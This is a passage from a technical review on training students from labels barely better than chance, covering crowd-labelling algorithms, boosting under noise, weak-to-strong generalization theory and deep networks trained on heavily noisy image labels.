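The algorithm has to find the experts itself. It gives each item to a random set of labellers, then alternates between scoring items and scoring labellers, much like Dawid and Skene's method. An item's score is the sum of its votes, weighted by how reliable each labeller seems. A labeller's score rises when their answers match the scores of the items they labelled. To weight a labeller's vote on an item, the algorithm uses only their answers to other items, so that an answer can't serve as evidence for itself.

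This works only if each labeller answers enough items. With ℓ votes per item and r items per labeller, the analysis requires

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1.

In the mixed crowd with 114 votes per item, each labeller would have to answer at least 24 items. Karger and colleagues found in simulations that, below the threshold, further rounds of their algorithm made the answers worse, and that it could do no better than a majority vote. They observed similar behaviour in other methods, including ones like Dawid and Skene's.

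### One label on many items or many labels on one

When the labels are for training a student, accurate answers to individual items matter only as far as they improve the student. A developer who can afford 6.8 million labels with 51 percent accuracy could buy 6,800 for each of 1,000 items, or one for each of 6.8 million items. If all errors are independent, majority votes in the first case are 95 percent accurate and equivalent to about 1,000 × 0.9² = 810 clean labels. The single labels in the second case are equivalent to 6.8 million × 0.02², or about 2,700.

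Spreading the labels does better because a majority vote discards information. It records a vote of 3,401 to 3,399 and a vote of 3,600 to 3,200 as the same label. The loss is smallest with only a few votes per item, and even then the majority label keeps only about 2/π, or 64 percent, of the effective clean labels. A student trained on the vote counts would avoid much of this loss, but it would still be trained on fewer different inputs.

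Correlation between labellers' errors can strengthen the case for spreading labels across items instead of collecting many per item. With ρ = 0.01, an unlimited number of votes raises an item's accuracy from 51 to about 58 percent, which makes the item worth about 0.025 effective clean labels. Just 63 single labels on different items are worth as much, if the labellers' shared errors have no pattern across items that the student can learn. If there is such a pattern, the student will learn it under either plan.

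The comparison assumes that new inputs are free and that the student can average out very noisy labels. Labelling each input several times makes more sense when inputs are scarce or expensive, or when the training method fails at high noise rates. It also lets the developer compare labellers, which is harder if no two label the same input. Karger and colleagues cite experiments by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis in which repeated labelling gave a considerable advantage.

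### Why boosting does not rescue a fixed labeller

Boosting methods combine many rules that are each slightly better than chance into one with arbitrarily high accuracy, so they seem well suited to this problem. They build the rules one at a time. After each rule, they give more weight to the training examples it got wrong, then fit the next rule to the reweighted examples. The final answer is typically a weighted vote of all the rules. AdaBoost, the best-known version, needs on the order of 1/γ² rules, where γ is each rule's edge over chance. With an edge of 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 rules.

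The rules don't have to be independent, because the reweighting forces each new rule to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. But the method needs true labels to identify those mistakes, and a near-chance supervisor doesn't provide them. It also doesn't provide the weak learner the method needs, which is a procedure that can find a new better-than-chance rule for any weighting of the examples.

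A fixed supervisor offers only one rule. Suppose it is right on 51 of 100 examples. AdaBoost then reweights the examples so that the 49 mistakes together count as much as the 51 correct answers. The supervisor's weighted accuracy is now exactly 50%, so its edge over chance is zero and it cannot improve the combined rule further. If all the weight were on the 49 mistakes, the supervisor would always be wrong.

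Even with a true weak learner, efficient black-box boosting can't generally get its error below the rate η of random label flips. Kalai and Servedio prove this limit in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise* and give an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to it. At η = 0.49, boosting can therefore guarantee only about 51 percent accuracy.

The limit arises because a weak learner can satisfy its definition with a useless rule. Suppose 48 percent of examples are really positive, and the weak learner must return rules with at least 50.5 percent accuracy. A rule that always answers "negative" is 52 percent accurate, so it qualifies, but it doesn't help the booster. To force a better rule, the booster must present examples of which about half are really positive. But with η = 0.49, only 49 percent of the examples labeled positive are really positive, so even discarding every negative-labeled example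 leaves too few positives. The booster could instead repeat a few examples many times, but the weak learner in the proof memorizes those and still answers "negative" to everything else.

Kalai and Servedio close this loophole with a stronger assumption. They define an "okay learner" as one whose rules beat chance when the two classes have equal weight, which means that their Youden index is above zero. This excludes the rule "always negative". With an okay learner, boosting can reach any accuracy at any rate η of random label flips below one half, in time that grows polynomially with 1/(1 − 2η). The learner must still find new rules from noisy labels, so the result doesn't help a developer who has only a fixed set of near-chance labellers.

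### Choosing supervisors by the errors that the student inherits

All the methods above are designed to make the combined labels as accurate as possible. But a student doesn't reproduce every error in its labels, so the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from.

In weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more accuracy on tasks where their predictions had initially differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they accounted for the accuracy gap between the two models, so much of the raw relationship may reflect that gap. On questions that the weak supervisor got right but the strong ceiling model got wrong, the trained student was right 42 percent of the time. Some of the student's accuracy therefore seems to come from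 knowledge that only the supervisor had.

Li and Cai develop a theory of this for students that predict numbers by combining fixed features linearly. For a basic student of this kind, the expected squared error is the error it would have with correct labels plus the part of the supervisors' error that it can represent. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases. The student's error is 3 when most of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 when most of it lies inside.

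The earlier example with three coin tosses, u, z and v, shows how this affects the choice of supervisor. The correct answer is u/2 + v in world A and −(u/2 + v) in world B. One supervisor reports 2u + z + v and the other reports −2u + z − v. The student can't use v, so it learns 2u + z from the first and −2u + z from the second. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
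| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student of the best mixture | 2 | 2 |

In world A, a developer with only supervisor 1 should use its answers directly, because the student loses v, which is useful there. In world B, the developer should train the student, because dropping v removes an error. The best mixture gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. Without correct answers, no method can make the right choice in both worlds. Equal weights are a reasonable compromise here, with an error of 2.25 in either world, but a developer who uses them still can't tell whether training on a given supervisor's labels would help.

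One correctly labelled input is enough to distinguish world A from world B, because the answer always has the same sign as v in world A and the opposite sign in world B.

Real problems take more clean labels, but Li and Cai prove that the number needed to choose a mixture depends mainly on the number of supervisors rather than the number of features the student uses. With m supervisors and n clean labels, the expected excess error over the best mixture is at most of the order of (m − 1)/n. For example, if the answers have an expected square of at most 1 at every input, 900 clean labels are enough to choose among mixtures of ten supervisors with an expected excess error of at most 0.01. This holds even if the student uses thousands of features. The number of clean labels needed to tell whether a student will beat the labels it learns from grows with the inverse square of the difference between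 their errors.

Assuming independent errors can further reduce the need for clean labels. With at least three supervisors, if each supervisor's errors are uncorrelated with what the student would learn from the others, the unlabeled data determine everything needed to choose the mixture except one number. Similarly, in Dawid and Skene's model, agreement determines every accuracy up to a common sign. Clean labels are then needed only to estimate that one number, and the excess error falls as 1/n however many supervisors there are.

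Li and Cai tested these results only on synthetic data, and the results don't cover yes-or-no labels with the usual classification losses or students whose features change during training. According to their theory, it is also risky to choose at random which inputs get clean labels. If the supervisors differ mainly on rare inputs, a random sample may contain none of those inputs, and more unlabeled data can't make up for the missing clean labels.

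## Image classifiers trained on labels that are mostly random

Li and Cai's theory assumes a student with fixed features, but deep neural networks learn their features during training. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such networks can learn from image labels that are mostly random. The experiments used MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small photographs and ImageNet's photographs in a thousand classes.

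Most label-noise experiments replace correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also means fewer correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept every correct label and added α random labels for each one, reusing the same images. At α = 100, each MNIST image appeared about 101 times in training, once with its correct label and otherwise with a random digit.

A random digit is correct one time in ten, so on average 11 of the 101 labels (10.9 percent) are correct, and each wrong digit gets 10 (9.9 percent). Guessing is right 10 percent of the time, so this supervisor is less than one percentage point better than chance.

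| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Share of labels that are correct | Chance | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 10% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 10% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.1% | 70% (true class among five guesses) |

Only the MNIST labels are close to chance. On ImageNet, the correct label is about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one.

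The network that reached 91 percent on MNIST was convolutional, meaning it detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image. A perceptron, a much simpler network with no hidden layers, reached 40 percent. Rolnick and colleagues trained each network at four learning rates and reported the best result. Someone with only the noisy labels would have to choose the learning rate another way and might do somewhat worse.

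### Why the random labels cancel out

To reach 91 percent accuracy, the network has to combine labels from many similar images. By a rough calculation, the most frequent of an image's 101 labels is correct for only about 16 percent of images, because the count for each digit fluctuates by about 3 and the correct digit leads by only 1 on average.

Suppose a group of similar-looking sevens has 1,010 labels. On average, 110 of them are "seven" and 100 are each of the other digits. Each label pushes up the network's score for its own digit and pushes down the scores for the others, with a strength that depends on the network's current prediction. If the network starts by giving every digit a probability of 10 percent, the total push is 110 − 101 = +9 for "seven" and 100 − 101 = −1 for every other digit. The 900 wrong labels almost cancel out because they are spread evenly over nine digits. The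 pushes balance when the network gives "seven" a probability of 10.9 percent and every other digit 9.9 percent, and this small lead is enough to make "seven" its answer.

Networks update their weights after small batches of examples, in which label errors cancel less completely. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made a network more robust to label noise. When they simulated infinitely large batches, its accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

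The errors don't have to be perfectly uniform. In a test on MNIST with 20 random labels for every correct one, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the correct one.

More noise required more data. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50, or 22,000 and 510,000 labels including the random ones. The number of correct labels needed grew slightly faster than α.

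This fits the inverse-square rule for random flips. The added labels contain no information, so they shrink every difference between classifiers by a factor of 1 + α. A set with n correct labels has n(1 + α) labels in total, and dividing by (1 + α)² gives n/(1 + α) effective clean labels. That is about 180 at α = 10 and 200 at α = 50, so the network needed nearly the same number in both cases.

### Learning the signal before the noise

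*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that several standard networks easily fitted image datasets in which every label was random. The networks could only memorize these labels, so their accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

In most of Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, each image had many contradictory labels, which makes memorization difficult. But they also ran a test with 2,500 correct MNIST labels in which each noisy label was attached to a different image, and the results were essentially the same.

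One reason is that networks tend to learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones, as *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found. The example with the sevens suggests why. At first, similar images push the network in the same direction. Once these pushes balance, the network can reduce its loss further only by memorizing the labels of individual images, using details that distinguish one image from another. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) describes the same order in deep linear networks, simplified networks whose training is easier to analyse. These networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and the noise late.

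*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that networks can memorize random labels and still learn useful features if the training images are randomly altered, because only the last layers fit the labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had memorized the same random labels still differed substantially on new images.

### What 80 and 90 percent noise mean

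Many papers test their methods on CIFAR-10 with 80 or 90 percent "symmetric noise", but the term refers to two procedures. In random replacement, the chosen share of images get labels drawn from all ten classes, so a tenth of them get their true label back. In wrong-label replacement, the new label is always one of the nine wrong classes. The table shows how close each version is to chance. The last column estimates how many clean labels the 50,000 noisy ones are worth, based on the information they carry.

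| Noise setting | Correct label | Each wrong label | Lead | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, random replacement | 28% | 8% | 20 points | 2,800 |
| 90%, random replacement | 19% | 9% | 10 points | 800 |
| 80%, wrong-label replacement | 20% | 8.9% | 11.1 points | 960 |
| 90%, wrong-label replacement | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Labels with 90 percent noise contain no information under wrong-label replacement. High scores at "90 percent noise" must therefore come from random replacement, where the correct class's lead is ten times as large as in the hardest MNIST experiment.

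*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) used random replacement for its main results. With ordinary training, accuracy peaked at 62.9 percent with 80 percent noise and 42.7 percent with 90 percent noise. By the last ten epochs (passes through the data), it had fallen to 26.1 and 16.8 percent as the network memorized wrong labels.

Rolnick and colleagues reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, although their labels were slightly less accurate than Li and colleagues' labels at 90 percent noise. They used a larger network and also had 11 labels for every correct one they started with, while Li and colleagues had one label per image.

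### How DivideMix separates clean labels from noisy ones

DivideMix, the method that Li and colleagues introduced, takes advantage of the order in which networks learn. Early in training, a network's loss tends to be lower on correct labels than on wrong ones. The method works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Train two networks on all the labels for ten epochs.
2. For each network, calculate the loss on every image and fit two bell curves to these losses. The probability that an image belongs to the curve with the lower losses is the estimated probability that its label is correct.
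3. Keep the labels that are probably correct. Discard the other labels but keep their images.
4. Give each network the division made by the other, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.
5. Blend each kept label with the network's own prediction, giving the label more weight if it is more likely to be correct. Replace each discarded label with the average prediction of the two networks.
6. Blend random pairs of images, together with their labels, and train on the results. Then return to step 2 for the next epoch.

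DivideMix reached 93.2 percent accuracy at 80 percent noise and 76.0 percent at 90 percent noise. Its accuracy in the last ten epochs was within a point of these figures, so it largely avoided memorization. With wrong-label replacement, it reached 79.8 percent at 80 percent noise.

Much of the improvement comes from using the images whose labels the method discards. A basic version, in which a single network divided its own data and then applied an existing method for partly labelled data, reached 70.1 percent accuracy at 90 percent noise. The labels in this setting are worth only about 800 clean ones, but the network can still learn what the images look like from all 50,000.

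### Human errors at the same noise rate

People's labeling errors are less evenly spread than random ones. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created CIFAR-10N by having three people label each training image. Its "Worst" set uses a wrong label whenever at least one person gave one, which makes 40 percent of its labels wrong. People often confused trucks with automobiles but rarely confused either with an animal.

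Wei and colleagues then made synthetic labels by mislabeling random images within each class, matching how often people confused each pair of classes. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was with human errors than with synthetic ones. Co-teaching+ trains two networks that select low-loss examples for each other. Early-learning regularization (ELR), from *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), penalizes a network for moving away from its earlier predictions.

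| Method | 9% wrong | About 18% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.4 | 4.5 to 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Co-teaching+ | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 2.6 |
| DivideMix | 0.0 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| ELR | −0.8 | −1.0 to −0.5 | −1.6 |

At 40 percent noise, ordinary training reached about 87 percent accuracy with the synthetic errors and 78 percent with the human ones, while the best methods lost little or no accuracy. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorize human errors more easily and suggested this is because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images.

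Real errors are not always more harmful than uniform synthetic ones. On a text dataset, *NoisywikiHow* (2023) found that models generalized much better with real errors than with uniform random ones at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, got almost the same accuracy with 40 percent uniform errors (73.0 percent) as with about 40 percent human errors (72.7 percent). Wei and colleagues' result shows more specifically that errors harm ordinary training more when they depend on the image as well as the class.

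Some researchers generate image-dependent label errors artificially. In *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020), for example, an image's error rates combine the rates for its parts. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that methods that select training examples can do considerably worse with image-dependent errors than with uniform ones. A truck that looks like a car may have a low loss even when labeled "automobile", so the method may keep the wrong label.

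Clothing1M has a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text, and about 38 percent of the labels are wrong. A statistical test in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) suggests that these errors also depend on the image. DivideMix reached 74.8 percent accuracy on this dataset, compared with 69.2 percent for ordinary training. Most of the images have no verified labels, so researchers can't make a matched synthetic version as Wei and colleagues did for CIFAR-10.

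The labels in both datasets are far more accurate than chance, so good results there don't show that a network could learn from people who do barely better than guessing.

### Extreme noise and pretrained features since 2025

DivideMix's 76.0 percent at 90 percent noise is no longer a leading score. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports 88.2 percent for its own method and 89.4 percent for UNICON, a competitor. PSSCL, another competitor, did well at 80 percent noise but dropped to 62.8 percent at 90 percent noise. Several methods that handled synthetic noise well did worse on Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with real labelling errors.

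Pretraining can help, but the choice of images matters. Szczecina and colleagues compared three starting points on CIFAR-10, using wrong-label replacement. One network started from random weights and another from weights trained on ImageNet. The third first learned to match altered copies of the same CIFAR-10 image, without using labels. All three then trained on the noisy labels for ten epochs.

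| Starting point | Accuracy at 40% noise | Accuracy at 80% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 73.0% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet weights | 81.9% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10 images without labels | 82.8% | 57.2% |

At 80 percent label noise, starting from ImageNet weights raised accuracy by only about 6 points, while pretraining on the task's own images doubled it. But DivideMix had reached 79.8 percent accuracy at the same noise level without pretraining, in a much longer training run. Pretraining therefore does not fully replace a method that deals with the wrong labels.

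Freezing the pretrained features doesn't prevent memorization either. A linear classifier on pretrained features resisted label noise well in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. But Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained one on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 1,280 features from an ImageNet network, and its accuracy fell from 88.8 percent with clean labels to 49.0 percent with 40 percent noise. With ten classes, the classifier had 12,800 weights, more than two for every image, which gave it enough capacity to fit individual errors.

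Wang and Zhang restored accuracy to 85.0 percent by keeping only the 60 directions in which the features varied most. A stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better, but they needed 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose its strength.

Frozen features can also make it harder to find wrong labels by their loss. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained small classifiers on skin images, using frozen features from DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels. The losses on correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53 to 61 percent, compared with a typical 20 to 30 percent when part of the pretrained model also adapts.

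Li and Wang's results are more mixed than their conclusion that selection by loss "fundamentally fails" in this setting. At 40 percent uniform noise, 95.2 percent of the labels were correct among the 39 percent of images with the lowest loss. When errors mostly confused similar diseases, this fell to 82.2 percent in a selection of about the same size. Compared with ordinary training, DivideMix scored about 4 points higher with uniform errors and slightly lower with errors between similar diseases. ELR did best with uniform errors, while a method that kept labels matching a classifier's predictions did best with the other kind.

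Some pretrained models, such as CLIP, which learned to match images with text, can classify images without any labels for the task. Noisy labels can't affect CLIP's accuracy when it is used this way, so a student trained on them should at least exceed that accuracy. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP without labels did moderately well on every dataset tested, but that noise-resistant training on unreliable labels did better. Training CLIP on its own predictions helped only a little, which suggests that the noisy labels supplied information CLIP did not already have.

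## A linear student that learns from a teacher close to guessing

The random label errors in the image experiments could average out because they were unrelated to the images. Wu and Sahai study a teacher (their term for the weak supervisor) that is a trained model, so its errors are a fixed function of the input, like those of the second 51 percent supervisor. They prove that, for linear models, a student's accuracy can approach 100 percent as its teacher's accuracy approaches 50 percent. The student could represent the teacher's rule exactly, including its errors, but with a suitable number of labels it learns the true rule instead.

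### The setup

Each input is a long list of numbers, called features, which follow bell curves centred on zero. Most features have about the same variance, but a few favoured ones vary much more. The correct answer is "yes" if one of the favoured features, called the decisive feature, is positive, and "no" if it is negative. Neither model is given the identity of the decisive feature in advance.

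The teacher sees only some of the student's features, including the decisive one, but the favoured features stand out less in the teacher's version. Both models are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and answer "yes" if the total is positive. Training follows the same order as in Burns and colleagues' experiment. The teacher learns from n correctly labeled inputs and then labels m new ones "yes" or "no", and the student learns from these m labels, using all its own features.

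Both models have more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the labels exactly. Each model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent also reaches if the weights start at zero. The student therefore fits every label it receives, including the wrong ones.

### The threshold in the number of weak labels

Wu and Sahai let the whole model grow with n. For the student,

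- p sets the number of features, n^p,
- r sets the number of favoured features, n^r,
- q sets the favoured features' share of the total variance, n^(−q), so they stand out less when q is larger.

The teacher has its own exponents, p_w, q_w and r_w, and the number of weak labels is m = n^u. According to Theorem 3.2, the student's error tends to zero as n grows if

u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)),

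and to one half if u is below this threshold.

The larger the sum q_w + r_w, the harder it is for the teacher to pick out the decisive feature. Its labels then contain only a faint trace of that feature, so the student needs more labels. The minimum reflects how easily the student can detect the trace. Its first term, 1 − r, shrinks as the number of favoured features grows, because more of them can match the labels by chance. The second term depends on the noise from all the ordinary features and grows as the favoured ones stand out more.

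The theorem also requires q_w + r_w > 1, u < q + r, and a technical upper limit on u. The teacher's accuracy tends to 50 percent if p_w + 1 − 2(q_w + r_w) is negative.

The table checks all this for a student with (p, q, r) = (3, 1, 0.3) and a teacher with (2, 1.5, 0.3).

| Requirement | In this setting |
|---|---|
| Valid student exponents: 0 < q < p − r | 0 < 1 < 2.7 |
| Valid teacher exponents: 0 < q_w < p_w − r_w | 0 < 1.5 < 1.7 |
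| Teacher tends to guessing: p_w + 1 − 2(q_w + r_w) < 0 | −0.6 < 0 |
| q_w + r_w > 1 | 1.8 > 1 |
| Enough weak labels | u > 1.8 − min(0.7, 1.4) = 1.1 |
| u < q + r | u < 1.3 |
| Technical limit: u < (p + 1 + q + r − q_w − r_w)/2 | u < 1.75 |

The student therefore succeeds for any u between 1.1 and 1.3. With n = 1,000, this corresponds to about 2,000 to 7,900 weak labels. The student has a billion features and the teacher has a million, and seven are favoured in each.

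Wu and Sahai give the teacher's accuracy as ½ + (1/π) arctan(n^(−0.6)), up to a constant factor multiplying the power of n. If that constant is one, the teacher beats chance by about half a percentage point at n = 1,000. A direct calculation from the model gives an exponent of −0.3 instead, and a margin of nearly 4 points. With either exponent, the teacher's accuracy approaches chance as n grows.

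### Why the student does not copy the errors

A thousand correct labels are too few for the teacher to identify which of its million features matter. Many features correlate slightly with the labels by chance, and the teacher gives each of them some weight. The decisive feature has more influence on the teacher's answer than any other single feature, but only about 11 percent as much as all the others combined. The direct calculation therefore puts the teacher's accuracy at about 54 percent.

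Suppose the student receives 5,000 of the teacher's labels. Their correlation with the decisive feature is about 0.09. In a sample of this size, an unrelated feature would typically have a correlation of about 0.014 by chance, so the decisive feature stands out clearly from the other six favoured ones. The teacher's errors come from its ordinary features, but each of these has a true correlation of only about 0.001 with the labels, which is too small to detect.

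The billion tiny correlations between ordinary features and the labels don't add up to a large effect, because the rule of smallest weights favours features with high variance. A favoured feature here has about 143,000 times the variance of an ordinary one, so if both have the same correlation with the labels, the favoured feature gets about 143,000 times as much influence on the student's answers. In what theorists call benign overfitting, the student still uses its ordinary features to fit the wrong labels exactly, but it changes each weight so little that the changes almost cancel out on new inputs.

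By a rough calculation, the student would be right about 83 percent of the time with 2,000 weak labels, 88 percent with 5,000 and 91 percent with 7,900. These figures are consistent with the inverse-square rule for random flips. A teacher with 54 percent accuracy has a signal factor of about 0.07, so 5,000 of its labels carry about as much information as 26 clean ones, which is enough to pick out one feature from seven most of the time. Wu and Sahai note in their proof that the teacher's edge must exceed about 1/√m, so the same rule also sets a minimum number of labels here.

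The student also needs the labels. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, cannot find the favoured features from the inputs alone in the range the theorem covers.

When a student has the same exponents as its teacher, the theorem's conditions for the student to succeed can't hold if the teacher fails. A model close to guessing therefore can't train an identical copy of itself to near-perfect accuracy.

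### Simulations with 50 correct labels

Wu and Sahai tested the theorem with teachers that had learned from only 50 correct labels. In one setting where they predicted success, the student had 2,500 features and the teacher about 240. They trained eight teachers and, for each one, 16 students at each of five label counts from 50 to about 160.

The teachers' accuracy was close to 50 percent. The students' accuracy rose gradually with the number of weak labels, with no jump at the threshold. Wu and Sahai report that the theory correctly predicted whether the student would succeed in all four settings they tested, two of each kind. Students trained on the same number of correct labels did better in every setting.

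A simpler student that averages the examples with the same label did significantly better than the student that fits every label exactly. This averaging approximates the first few steps of gradient descent. Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models, where stopping training early often helped.

### Limits of the result

The jump from 50 to 100 percent accuracy depends on a single favoured direction determining the correct answer. Wu and Sahai expect that when a mixture of many directions determines it, which is more realistic, accuracy will move between intermediate levels instead. The theorem also describes only what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't give a student's accuracy for a particular number of labels.

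More labels may eventually harm the student. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher once the labels far outnumber the features. In the worked example, that would take well over a billion labels, and the student's accuracy would fall from about 90 percent to the teacher's 54. Imitation could start with far fewer labels if the teacher's errors came mainly from a direction along which the student's features vary fairly strongly, because the student would then give that direction enough weight to copy the errors.

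The model reasonably approximates a real network only when finetuning barely changes the network's features or when developers train a linear classifier on them. In both cases, pretraining has to make the decisive direction stand out before the student sees any weak labels.

### An error bound that depends on the teacher

Several other theories seem less hopeful about a teacher near chance. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

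teacher's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√D,

where D measures how much the student's predicted probabilities differ from the teacher's, and C is a constant. They measure both errors and D with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the correct answer is certain, a model's error on one input is −ln of the probability it gives to that answer.

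Training on the teacher's predictions makes D smaller, which brings the two errors closer together. Yao and colleagues conclude that the training objective probably limits the student's improvement, and that a good student needs a good teacher. They tested this with GPT-2 and Pythia models, which had to pick the less harmful of two replies. The same student became more accurate when its teacher was larger. Other theories predict this too, so the result doesn't rule out an accurate student trained by a teacher near chance.

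Near chance, this kind of error says very little about accuracy. Take a teacher that gives every answer a probability of 0.51 and is right 51 percent of the time. If its errors have no pattern that the student can use, the student learns the average of the teacher's probabilities. The correct answer then gets

0.51 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.5002.

The student always prefers the correct answer, so its accuracy is 100 percent. But its KL error is 0.6927, barely below the teacher's 0.6929. D is only about 0.0002, so the bound easily holds with C = 1. The bound prevents the student from becoming much more confident than its teacher, but it still allows a large gain in accuracy.

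Yao and colleagues also state a theorem about calibration error, but this example shows that it can't be correct as stated. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 2. According to the theorem, the student's calibration error exceeds the teacher's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−D)), or about 0.03 here. The teacher's calibration error is 0, but the student's is about 1, because it is right every time with a confidence of only 50.02 percent.

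### Mislabeled inputs with correctly labeled neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses expansion conditions, which require inputs the teacher mislabels to have enough correctly labeled inputs nearby. A student that treats similar inputs alike can then correct the teacher's mistakes.

In a simplified version of the argument, all inputs have the same correct answer. The student is assumed to give neighbouring inputs the same answer and to match at least as many of the teacher's labels as the true rule does. If it copies the wrong label on some group of mislabeled inputs, it must also be wrong on all their correctly labeled neighbours. If every such group has more correctly labeled neighbours than members, copying the wrong labels loses more matches than it gains, so the student learns the true rule.

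This requirement becomes much stricter near chance. When 10 percent of labels are wrong, the correctly labeled inputs that have a mislabeled neighbour must make up more than 10 percent of all inputs, or about a ninth of the correctly labeled ones. When 49 percent are wrong, more than 96 percent of the correctly labeled inputs must have a mislabeled neighbour, so the errors have to be spread almost everywhere.

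In the earlier threshold example where the supervisor's errors depend on the last two digits, every 100 consecutive numbers contain 49 mislabeled inputs and 51 correctly labeled ones. The condition holds there if all numbers in such a block count as neighbours. It fails in the example where the errors fill a wide band around the boundary, because most mislabeled inputs have no correctly labeled neighbours.

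Wu and Sahai's student succeeds for a similar reason. It treats inputs with the same favoured features as nearly alike, even if their ordinary features differ. The teacher's answer depends mostly on the ordinary features, so it varies within such a group and is right slightly more than half the time in almost every group. Expansion therefore doesn't rule out success at 51 percent, but in this simple form it doesn't show how many labels the student needs to detect such a small majority.

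### A gain that can be large without any learning

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study models that predict numbers and measure errors by their squares. They prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the student's remaining error on the teacher's labels. The student must be able to represent the truth, and the set of rules available to it must include every average of two of its members. The formula applies to a student that fits the teacher as well as these rules allow, with unlimited data.

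To apply the theorem near chance, let +1 stand for "yes" and −1 for "no". A teacher with 51 percent accuracy is off by 2 on 49 percent of inputs, so its mean squared error is 0.49 × 4 = 1.96. Suppose the student always outputs c times the correct answer, and training adjusts only c, a number between 0 and 1. The best fit to the teacher is c = 0.02, which leaves a misfit of 0.9996. The theorem then guarantees that the student's error is at most 0.9604.

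The guaranteed gain is large, but a student would gain just as much from a teacher that tossed a coin for each label. That teacher has an error of 2. Its student would output zero for every input, so the misfit and the student's error would both be 1, and the student would improve on the teacher by 1 without learning anything. In the 51 percent example, 0.96 of the gain likewise comes from the student's outputs being closer to zero than the teacher's, and only about 0.04 comes from information in the labels.

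A squared error of 0.9604 doesn't guarantee an accurate student either. The student in the example is always right because its output is 0.02 times the correct answer, which has the correct sign. But another model could give the exact answer on 4 percent of inputs and be slightly on the wrong side of zero on all the others. It would have nearly the same error and an accuracy of 4 percent. Near chance, the theorem should be used with a random-label control, which trains the same student on labels chosen by coin toss, and a separate measurement of accuracy.

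If the student can represent the teacher exactly and is trained on its numerical outputs, the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero. Any improvement must then come from something else, such as a limited number of labels.

### Too few labels and too many

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that limiting the number of labels can by itself let a student beat its teacher. The paper's first teacher and student have the same features and the same training rule. Both predict numbers and fit their training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. The student beats the teacher only when m, the number of inputs the teacher labels, is in an intermediate range. With too few labels, the student learns too little of the true signal, and with too many it also learns the teacher's errors.

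For example, suppose the correct answer depends on 10 features with very high variance, and another 990 features are irrelevant. The true answers have an average square of 1, and the teacher's squared error is also 1, so it does no better than always answering zero. Of this error, 0.2 comes from wrong weights on the 10 useful features and 0.8 from weights on the irrelevant ones. The table gives rough estimates of the student's error.

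| Labels from the teacher | Error copied on useful features | Error copied on irrelevant features | Error from having few labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 900 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

With 100 labels, the student can learn the weights of the 10 useful features but can copy only about a tenth of the teacher's error on the other 990. With 1,000 labels, it would reproduce the teacher exactly.

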